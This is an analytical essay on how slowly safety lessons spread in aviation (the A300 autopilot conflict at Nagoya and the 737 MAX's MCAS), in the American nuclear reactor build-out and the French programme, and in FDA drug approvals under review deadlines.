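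On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya in Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, the manoeuvre in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away. The crew then switched on the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* reports that the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend, which moved the elevators at the tail. The autopilot, still in go-around mode, turned the horizontal stabiliser, which has about three times the elevators' area, the other way. When the captain took over and added power, the nose rose to over 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

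Pushing the wheel with a force of 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode, and no alarm warned the pilots that the stabiliser was moving. The NTSB (1994) used the flight recorders to rule out any failure of the engines, structure or flight controls. It found that Boeing and Douglas aircraft already had several ways of disconnecting the autopilot or warning the crew when pilot and autopilot were in conflict, and thought that either would probably have prevented the crash.

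Airbus knew of the danger too. The same conflict had occurred on an A300 in March 1985, on another near Helsinki in January 1989, and on an A310 near Moscow in February 1991. The A310 climbed steeply and stalled repeatedly before its crew regained control. Airbus sent airlines summaries of these incidents, but investigators later found that they lacked the detail airlines needed to understand the hazard. In June 1993 Airbus issued a bulletin about new software that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying force to the controls. The software was ready by September. The conflict at Nagoya began at about 1,000 feet, which was within the range the software covered.

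Airbus had classed the flight computer modification as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to delay it until the computers needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve factors that led to the crash. One is that the modification had not been made, and another is that Airbus had not made it mandatory and French regulators had not promptly ordered it.

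Taiwanese regulators ordered the computer modification within a week of the crash, and China Airlines had finished it by 7 September. But French and American regulators disagreed about the urgency. The French directive of August gave airlines 24 months to make the change, while the American one of November gave them 60 days.

The FAA took far longer to act on the general lesson. The agency reports that in early 2011, nearly 17 years after the Nagoya crash, it proposed a broad rule requiring designers to limit crew errors and help crews catch them.

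### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, was the latest version of a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff says Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's approval. The president of the American Airlines pilots' union told Congress that Boeing had wanted the MAX to feel like older 737s so airlines could save on training.

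Boeing claimed, in effect, that nearly all of a pilot's experience on the old 737 would carry over to the MAX. Both pilots of the first MAX to crash had over 4,000 hours on 737s, but they had not heard of one of its systems and could not have learned about it from that experience.

MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the use of the cut-off switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

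The FAA issued a directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software. The aircraft kept flying after the FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December. The analysis predicted 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix, as Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reported.

The FAA's figures make this seemingly reckless decision easier to understand. The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years (45 in some accounts), which works out to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years or so. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until then would accumulate only about 270 aircraft-years, with a roughly 3% chance of another crash.

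The actual record was much worse. By late October the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft over 17 months of service, so it had at most 340 aircraft-years of use, and one aircraft had already crashed. At that rate, another crash before July was more likely than not. One crash is thin evidence, and the directive was meant to reduce the risk, but the 3% figure depends on the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 pilots would react correctly when MCAS misfired. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and he called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

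In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and the crash killed 157 people. China, the European Union and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the Lion Air crash and the FAA's grounding.

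Aerospace America reported that FAA Administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision not to ground the fleet after the first crash, saying the agency had thought its directive was sufficient. In 2022, a National Academies panel proposed 13 improvements to how the FAA assesses such risks, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

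Investigators agreed on what the MCAS software had done, but not fully on the causes of the crashes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, while the Ethiopian report focused on MCAS. Flightradar24 reported that American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments on the Ethiopian report. The Americans accepted that MCAS was a cause but thought the crew's handling of the aircraft and the airline's preparation mattered too.

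### Pilots who are surprised by automation

The Nagoya crash led the FAA to examine whether the problem extended beyond one autopilot. Its team of specialists studied highly automated aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, using accident reports, confidential incident reports, research and meetings with pilots and manufacturers. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) reported that pilots of every aircraft type studied had trouble keeping track of modes, and that "What is it doing now?" was a common question in the cockpit. It also found that automated aircraft were generally safer than the previous generation. Both findings can be true if automation prevented more accidents than it caused.

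The team made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), including that the FAA make more use of precursors to measure safety. Ten years after the report, the FAA and the industry began a study to update it, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations. By 2013, several new airliners had entered service, including the A380 and the 787. The tendency to misunderstand machines returns with each new design, unlike a bad valve seal, which can be replaced.

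Researchers had been studying these surprises since the 1980s. The psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots and found that many were still surprised by the automation after a year or more of flying with it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1994) gave 20 airline pilots tasks in a simulator based on the 737-300. Most of the difficulties arose because pilots had lost track of the active mode or didn't understand how the modes interacted, often in unusual situations with little time to think. Pilots rarely meet such situations in ordinary flying, so thousands of uneventful hours may do little to correct a mistaken idea of how the automation works.

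A later study by Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses, published in Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999), followed 147 Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757, most of them to their first cockpit with electronic displays. Over a year later, 99 were still responding. These pilots were less apprehensive about automation than those in earlier studies, though they worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look out of the window. The researchers thought automation had by then proved itself to sceptical pilots. But the pilots were volunteers from one airline, and their approval of a system doesn't show that they understood it.

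### How long the lessons took

For three of the faults, the feedback lag is fairly easy to measure.

| Fault | First known failure | Grounding | Fix in use or approved | Deaths after the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue in the Comet's cabin | January 1954 | April 1954, after 3 months | Redesigned Comet carries passengers, October 1958, after 57 months | 21 |
| Conflict with the A300's autopilot | March 1985 | None | China Airlines' fleet modified, September 1994, after 114 months | 264 |
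| MCAS on the 737 MAX | October 2018 | March 2019, after 4.5 months | FAA lets the MAX fly again, November 2020, after 25 months | 346 |

Regulators can protect passengers before engineers have a fix by grounding an aircraft. The Comet took more than twice as long to fix as the MAX, but for most of that time nobody was flying on the unrepaired aircraft. Grounding becomes much harder once airlines depend on an aircraft type, as Collingridge would have predicted.

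The causes of delay also differed, and faster investigation would have helped only with the Comet. Engineers could not have repaired the Comet in March 1954 because they didn't know what was wrong with it. By December 2018, the FAA knew that MCAS needed a redesign, and the A300's new software had been ready for about seven months before the crash at Nagoya.

Slower change might not have helped with the A300 either. Airbus brought out the A320, A340 and A330 during those 114 months, so the interval between new models was much shorter than the feedback lag. But the newer aircraft had sidesticks that disconnect the autopilot when the pilot pushes firmly, so their passengers escaped the old fault before it was fixed on the A300. With the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing kept an old design and changed one part of it in a way that few people noticed. Its pilots might have been better prepared for an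 aircraft that was obviously new.

Case reports can't show how common these problems are, and warning signs look clearer after a crash. To judge whether Airbus should have treated the incidents of 1985 to 1991 as urgent, one would need to know how many equally alarming incidents never led to a crash.

Manufacturers still have to judge whether a fault is dangerous, in old aircraft as well as new ones. In November 2025 an engine separated from an old MD-11 freighter during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. American investigators found fatigue cracks in the engine's mount, and reported in January 2026 that Boeing had written to airlines in 2011 about earlier failures of a bearing in the mount. Boeing had concluded at the time that such failures would not endanger a flight.

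## The scale-up of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s

American electricity companies ordered nearly all of their nuclear reactors in the twelve years from 1963, and many of these reactors were several times larger than any then in operation. The buyers therefore committed to designs years before anyone could learn from how those designs failed. New generations of airliners, by contrast, arrived about once a decade, which left more time to learn from each one.

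Nearly all the reactors were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the uranium fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Engineers had developed them partly from submarine reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

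### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

In 1962 reactors were small and their electricity was expensive. Engineers expected larger ones to be cheaper per kilowatt, but utilities did not want to bear the risk of building them. General Electric removed that risk in December 1963, when it agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt. People called such contracts "turnkey" because the manufacturer would design, build, license and test the plant before handing it over. Coal plants then cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt and used more expensive fuel, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978).

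General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build nuclear plants at fixed prices, and utilities had signed 13 of these turnkey contracts by mid-1966 (14 by some counts). Both manufacturers lost heavily. The plants cost an estimated $2.3 billion to build, while utilities reported costs of only $1.25 billion, according to Montgomery and Quirk, who call the estimated losses educated guesses at best. General Electric stopped offering fixed prices in June 1966. By then utilities were willing to buy reactors at their own risk, and they ordered another 44 in the next year and a half (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016, *Innovation Pathway Study*). Philip Sporn, a former head of American Electric Power's service company, called this surge in orders the "great bandwagon market", according to the NRC's *The Context of Nuclear Regulation*.

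Sizes in the table are in megawatts of electricity, and "on order" covers reactors awaiting a permit, under construction or in testing. The unit counts come from Montgomery and Quirk, and the operating sizes up to 1969 from Spinrad (1980), in *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*.

| End of year | Largest unit operating | Largest unit ordered so far | Units operating | Units on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
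| 1963 | 265 | 620 | 5 | 11 |
| 1967 | 265 | about 1,100 | 9 | 51 |
| 1969 | 620 | about 1,150 | 12 | 69 |
| 1974 | about 1,050 | just over 1,300 | 46 | 141 |

At the end of 1967, the largest reactor on order was about four times the size of the largest in operation. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in a history of the industry quoted in the Texas Observer (1979), put the ratio for 1968 at six.

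By the time Oyster Creek opened in December 1969, utilities had ordered 87 reactors since 1963. By the end of 1973, when the first reactors of over 1,000 megawatts had only just begun to supply power, they had ordered 198 of the 231 they would order by the end of 1974. Collingridge thought large units with long lead times were hard to correct because so many are ordered before anyone has much experience of running them.

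### Why utilities did not wait

Oyster Creek took six years from contract to operation, and few utilities thought they could wait that long. Demand for electricity was growing quickly, and the cost of building coal plants was rising by 15% or more a year. Regulated utilities could also usually pass higher costs on to their customers. Montgomery and Quirk argue that most utilities chose sensibly, given what they knew.

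Utilities knew little about what reactors cost. In 1966 and 1967 they seem to have based their estimates on turnkey prices, which left out the manufacturers' losses. General Electric admitted in its 1967 annual report that earlier commitments to win customers were still affecting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association pointed out what this implied about the price of reactors, but coal competed with nuclear power, so he was not a neutral adviser.

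Engineers also expected savings from size. Spinrad explains a common rule of thumb that a plant's cost rises with its output to the power of two-thirds, so doubling the size cuts the cost per kilowatt by about 21%. He saw a tension between this saving and learning by repetition, since a country that builds larger plants builds fewer of them. Utilities could get 10,000 megawatts from either fifty reactors of 200 megawatts or ten of 1,000. If costs also fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the fiftieth small reactor and the tenth large one would cost about the same per kilowatt. The small reactors would also have given engineers five times as many chances to learn from building and starting up a reactor, though the first few would have been expensive.

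Gillespie and colleagues describe a government analysis that found larger reactors cost more per kilowatt than smaller ones because they took much longer to build. They would have been cheaper if construction had taken the same time.

Experience was also spread across many utilities. About half of those that bought reactors bought only one, and only a tenth acted as their own construction manager or engineer. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff couldn't keep up with permit applications. A typical construction permit took about 12 months for applications filed in mid-1966 and 41 months for those filed in mid-1970. Opponents of nuclear power caused some of the delay, but Montgomery and Quirk found that overloaded reviewers caused much of the early increase.

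### Core cooling and the limit on size

A reactor's fuel is radioactive, so it keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. In the small reactors of the 1950s, engineers relied on the containment, the strong, airtight building around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the containment. Because of the jump in scale, experience with small reactors was a poor guide to the safety of large ones. Safety now depended much more on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the reactor after a leak, and nobody had tested one at full size.

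In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor about nine inches across. Most of the water escaped through a simulated break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no better experimental evidence that one would work. After criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened public hearings in January 1972. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) reports that the hearings lasted 18 months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused the AEC of silencing doubters on its own staff. The AEC then adopted new criteria for emergency cooling and applied them to reactors it had already licensed, which it rarely did with major requirements.

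A better test came only in December 1978, when engineers in Idaho deliberately let the cooling water escape from a small nuclear reactor. The fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. The critics had been right that the AEC couldn't show its systems would work, but they had probably overestimated the danger. About 70 reactors were operating by then, so if the critics had also been right about the danger, the test would have come much too late.

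The Atomic Energy Commission's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) also limited new reactors to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity, until people had enough experience with larger plants. The commission explained that the constant growth in size had forced designers to modify their plants and had taken up a great deal of reviewers' time. The limit was sensible but late, and because it matched the largest designs of the time, it did not affect the dozens of large reactors that utilities had already ordered.

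### Browns Ferry, Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables and set fire to the foam sealant around them. Workers had put out a similar fire two days earlier. According to the NRC, this one burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors affected. The plant had backup systems, but designers had run their cables close together, so one fire could disable several. This kind of failure, known as a common-cause failure, had little to do with the size of the reactor. The NRC published detailed fire rules for existing plants in November 1980, more than five years after the fire.

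The next warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system had plenty of water and turned off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

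Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, had sold similar reactors to other utilities. Within two months one of its engineers proposed telling them all not to turn off the emergency pumps too early, and another repeated the warning in February 1978. The company still hadn't sent the instruction by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for over two hours, and about half of the core melted.

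For years engineers and their critics had worried mainly about the sudden break of a large pipe. The leak at Three Mile Island was small, and the emergency system worked until the operators turned it down. A similar incident had occurred eighteen months earlier, and almost all of its lessons applied to Three Mile Island. A letter from Babcock & Wilcox would have been enough to warn its customers.

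The table shows how many reactors each lesson came too late for. Each count is the latest one Montgomery and Quirk give from before the event, except for the Three Mile Island counts, which are approximate.

| Problem | Date | Units operating | Units on order | Cost of putting it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about emergency core cooling | January 1972 | 21 | 89 | Changes to licensed reactors; Indian Point 1 in New York closed in 1974 because its system did not comply |
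| Growth in reactor size | March 1973 | 29 | 88 | None for existing orders |
| Browns Ferry fire | March 1975 | 46 | 141 | New fire barriers and cable routes at existing plants; two reactors shut for about 18 months |
| Stuck valve at Davis-Besse | September 1977 | 59 | 134 | Very little, if the manufacturer had sent the instruction |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | about 70 | about 90 | About $1 billion to clean up the damaged reactor, plus changes at other plants |

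Refitting costs are hard to total because owners often made several changes during one shutdown. The cost could lead owners to close an old plant. Commonwealth Edison estimated that bringing Dresden 1, a 200-megawatt reactor from 1960, up to the new standards would cost over $300 million, and retired it instead. Refitting was easier to justify for larger and newer reactors.

### Whether speed made reactors less safe

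No American power reactor has had an accident with a large release of radioactive material. The NRC estimated that even the Three Mile Island accident gave about two million people nearby an average dose of only about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray does. The containment held, which supports Morone and Woodhouse's view that strict initial precautions can make up for unforeseen mistakes.

At the time, however, this record was short. American reactors had operated for just under 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. By the rule of three, that many years without a large release show only that the chance was below about one in 160 per reactor per year. With 70 reactors, a chance at that limit would still have meant a large release every two or three years on average. The country has now accumulated more than 4,500 reactor-years, which lowers the limit to roughly one in 1,500, but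 most of that experience comes from reactors modified after 1979.

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 tried to calculate the danger in advance, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a melted core in the first 500 reactor-years was only about 2.5%. The study was probably too optimistic about the reactors of the 1970s, though one accident isn't enough to refute its estimate.

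Slower ordering would have helped most with core cooling, since engineers could have finished their experiments before utilities bought dozens of large reactors. It is less clear that slower ordering would have prevented the other accidents. A fleet half the size would have had fewer reactors at risk from a stuck valve, but it would also have had fewer precursor incidents to learn from, and passing on those lessons would still have depended on Babcock & Wilcox sending the letter.

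Benson offers some statistical evidence that slower licensing was safer. Reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review later had about 4% fewer reported minor safety incidents, after allowing for their age, technology and some other differences. He warns that the data do not establish cause and effect. Reviewers may have found more faults when they took longer, or the reactors with longer reviews may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the risk of a serious accident.

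Bridges provide a longer record of engineers scaling up designs beyond their experience. Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, observed that major failures had come about thirty years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and the steel box-girder bridges at Milford Haven and Melbourne in 1970. The first engineers to use a new type of bridge were careful, but their successors made it longer or lighter until something that had hardly mattered before, such as wind on a slender deck, brought one down. Five dates chosen from many bridge failures are weak evidence of a regular cycle. The explanation is more convincing because investigators could trace it in individual collapses. It suggests that scaling up slowly is dangerous too if engineers forget why the first designs worked. Reactor manufacturers scaled up much faster,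 from 60 megawatts in 1957 to orders for reactors of over 1,300 megawatts by 1973.

### Rising costs in America and France

The financial harm is much better documented. The average reported cost of a new American reactor rose from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, far faster than general inflation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. Even among plants built to the same standard design, the first was the cheapest in three of the four designs examined.

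Bupp and Derian attributed the rise in reactor costs mainly to the growing size and complexity of reactors. *Right-Sizing Reactors* (Lovering, 2025) explains that a 1981 study by Charles Komanoff put more of the blame on the complexity that safety and environmental rules demanded. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* also blames regulation, and rejects the claim that costs rose because manufacturers kept changing their designs. An article in the magazine *Regulation* adds that safety systems can interfere with each other, much as Perrow feared, so some of the spending may not have improved safety.

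Public opposition also caused delay. In 1971 a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, while those for applications under review at the time took 40. Montgomery and Quirk concluded that shortages and overloaded reviewers caused most of the cost increases before 1970, and that opponents' interventions and the stricter rules that resulted were the main causes afterwards. Benson cites a 1979 study that attributed the delays mostly to regulators' real uncertainty about safety and found that opponents' procedural manoeuvres had little effect.

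Bad management is a good explanation for some of the worst projects, because other utilities did well under the same rules. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) found that the difficulties could be overcome, since enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost and run them safely. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and site supervision. They quote a government database that lists new rules, repeated design changes, rework and low morale as causes.

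Regulation and haste partly overlap as explanations. A new rule is cheapest to follow before construction starts and most expensive when a plant is half built or finished. From 1971 to 1976, about 90 to 140 reactors were on order at any time, so each late lesson affected many unfinished plants. With fewer orders, the same rules would have cost much less.

France built reactors even faster for its size, but with far fewer designs and one national utility. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, lists six series:

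| Series | Megawatts each | Reactors | Construction period | Average months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 |

Grubler estimates that the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation. He had no accounts for individual reactors, so he worked this out from yearly spending and construction dates. France's national audit office later published plant-level figures, which suggest that costs only roughly doubled between the first plant and the most expensive one. On either estimate, costs rose despite standard designs and a stable regulator.

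Grubler blames larger reactors and the effort to replace American components with French ones, especially in the N4, and thinks better safety features contributed little. Lovering notes that costs rose very little within each series and jumped when a series of larger reactors began. This fits the idea that builders lose experience when the design changes, but that idea does not explain as well why American costs rose within standard designs. Lovering adds that South Korea and China brought costs down by building standard designs at a measured pace. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently checked cost data from those countries are largely missing.

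The French programme also shows that rapid building doesn't require rapid changes in design. But the French still took risks. Their first reactors followed the design of Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, and France had ordered at least a dozen reactors before that plant entered service in 1976.

### What changed after 1979

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its staff collect reports of mishaps from every plant, pick out those that could happen elsewhere, and send the lessons to all members. They also inspect plants and help to train operators. After Davis-Besse, Babcock & Wilcox's engineers had depended on their managers to pass on a warning, whereas INPO gave people outside the company the job of finding and spreading such warnings. The NRC also set up an office to study operating experience.

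Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate. The Office of Technology Assessment described all reactors as, in a sense, hostages to the worst-performing ones, because public acceptance depended on every plant being safe. A utility could lose its own licence to operate if another utility had a meltdown, whereas a software company may gain customers when a rival's product fails.

Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but the technology had also stopped changing. Orders had collapsed several years before Three Mile Island, and every American reactor that opened in the 1980s and 1990s had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. Operators could apply what they learned to the same machines for decades. The industry still missed some warnings. In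 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, although the industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years.

According to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, utility executives asked for simpler reactors with larger safety margins but rejected radical departures from light-water technology. Later designs that manufacturers called Generation III+ were supposed to reduce the risk of accidents like Three Mile Island, though Thomas (2025), in *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?*, points out that the term had no clear definition.

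### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders to speed up nuclear construction. They told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. They also created a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises test reactors. The programme's goal was for at least three of them to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. Designs that the department has tested can then get a faster NRC review.

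The AEC took only about a year to issue a construction permit in 1966, so an 18-month review is not especially hasty by past standards. But most of the companies chosen for the pilot programme plan to cool their reactors with gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water. Reviewers can apply less of what they know about light-water reactors to these designs, so they may need more time.

If the programme stays a programme of tests, it avoids the worst feature of the 1960s, because the reactors are small and few, and engineers can find faults before anyone builds a fleet. This is close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommended. However, starting a reactor by a given date shows only that it can run. Stuck valves, corrosion and operators' misunderstandings may take years to appear.

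The commercial plans could bring back the old pattern of selling dozens of reactors before the first has run for long. Lovering, who writes for a group that promotes advanced reactors, expects small factory-made reactors to become cheaper than large ones within the first dozen units if manufacturers get enough orders to justify building factories. General Electric may have had a similar hope in 1963, when by one account it expected to break even after three plants. Manufacturers that need many orders before they can build cheaply have good reason not to wait for operating experience before selling more.

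One alternative is to build more AP1000s, the large light-water reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first two opened about seven years late and $17 billion over budget, but some energy experts argue that builders should use what they learned there instead of starting again with a new design.

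## Drug approval speed and safety problems found after approval

The 18-month limit on reactor reviews is new, but American drug regulators have worked to deadlines since 1992. They have approved hundreds of new drugs since then, some in a rush to meet the deadline, and researchers have checked which ones later proved dangerous. Drug approvals are therefore a good test of whether haste makes a safety review worse. They are less useful for studying rapid technical change, because a drug stays the same after approval and lessons about it don't go out of date.

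### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 an American company sold a syrup of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. No law required the company to test the mixture for safety, and it did not. The syrup killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug.

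A West German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Thousands of their babies were born with missing or shortened limbs, but doctors did not connect this with the drug until late 1961. The United States largely avoided these birth defects because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the application to sell the drug incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period after which it would have been approved automatically. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required evidence of a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety.

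Legislators learned from both disasters, and each time they chose to rely more on anticipating harm, which slowed approval. In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008), but reviews grew longer as the agency added new checks after thalidomide.

### Harms that trials miss

Before approval, a company usually tests a drug on a few thousand people at most. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 5,000 cases among five million users. Trials are also short and leave out many kinds of patient. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, give the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for night-time acid reflux in adults. Many paediatricians prescribed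 it to babies, 24 of whom reportedly died.

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA depends heavily on doctors to notice and report suspected reactions to it. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of reactions are reported to the FDA's voluntary reporting system. The FDA can also require manufacturers to run further studies. If a danger is serious, the drug may come off the market or get a boxed warning. This is the FDA's most serious warning, and it appears inside a black border on the official instructions for doctors.

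To measure how long safety problems take to emerge, Lasser and colleagues searched 26 annual volumes of the standard American drug reference book for boxed warnings added after approval. Of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 had acquired such a warning or come off the market. Many had been on sale for only a few years, so the researchers estimated that a new drug had about a 20% chance of either outcome over 25 years. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied a later group of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence, with further studies to follow.

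| Drugs | What counted as a safety problem | Share affected | Delay after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 new drugs, 1975–99 | Boxed warning or withdrawal | 20% over 25 years (estimated) | Half of withdrawals within 2 years; half of all warnings and withdrawals within 7 |
| 222 new drugs, 2001–10 | Boxed warning, withdrawal or FDA safety notice | 32% | Median of 4.2 years to the first |
| 52 cancer drugs, 2011–20 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69% | Median of 2.2 years to the first |

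The later studies also counted milder problems, so the shorter delays lower in the table don't show that detection has become faster. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and new warnings. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, in a review of 560 drugs, the overall time to the first safety action did not change significantly, although some actions came earlier.

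Lessons about one drug can also be slow to reach similar drugs. Beta-blockers are a common type of heart drug, and suddenly stopping them can make heart disease worse. The reference book carried a boxed warning about this for timolol in 1983, for metoprolol in 1985 and for atenolol in 1987. Three other beta-blockers still had no such warning when Lasser and colleagues checked, although much of what was learned from the first three probably applied to them too.

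A new drug can reach millions of people before its safety problems are found. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that came off the market between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of the five had been on sale for less than two years. Lasser and colleagues advised doctors to avoid new drugs when older ones work as well. This would limit the harm from unknown dangers, much as a staged rollout does, but some patients would still have to take the new drug for anyone to learn about it.

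Some of the dangers were known before approval. The FDA approved the bowel drug alosetron in February 2000, although trials had linked it to ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. The drug was off the market by November for that reason. Reviewers had the evidence they needed but misjudged it, a mistake one might expect from people short of time.

### Deadlines as a natural experiment

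Critics had complained since the 1970s that the FDA was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to complete 90% of reviews on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which appeared to offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month deadline was cut to 10 in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once a review was late, the agency had less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the 90% target.

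Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used these deadlines as a natural experiment in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times under the same law. This is a better test than comparing drugs approved before and after 1992, because medicine and the monitoring of side effects also changed over that time.

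The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in those two months as at other times. Of the 97 drugs it approved then, 14 later came off the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, compared with 7 of the 216 others. The length of a drug's review did not predict these problems, so they seemed to come from the FDA running out of time.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger 2012 study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, shows how strongly the deadlines affected the FDA's timing. The agency was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did.

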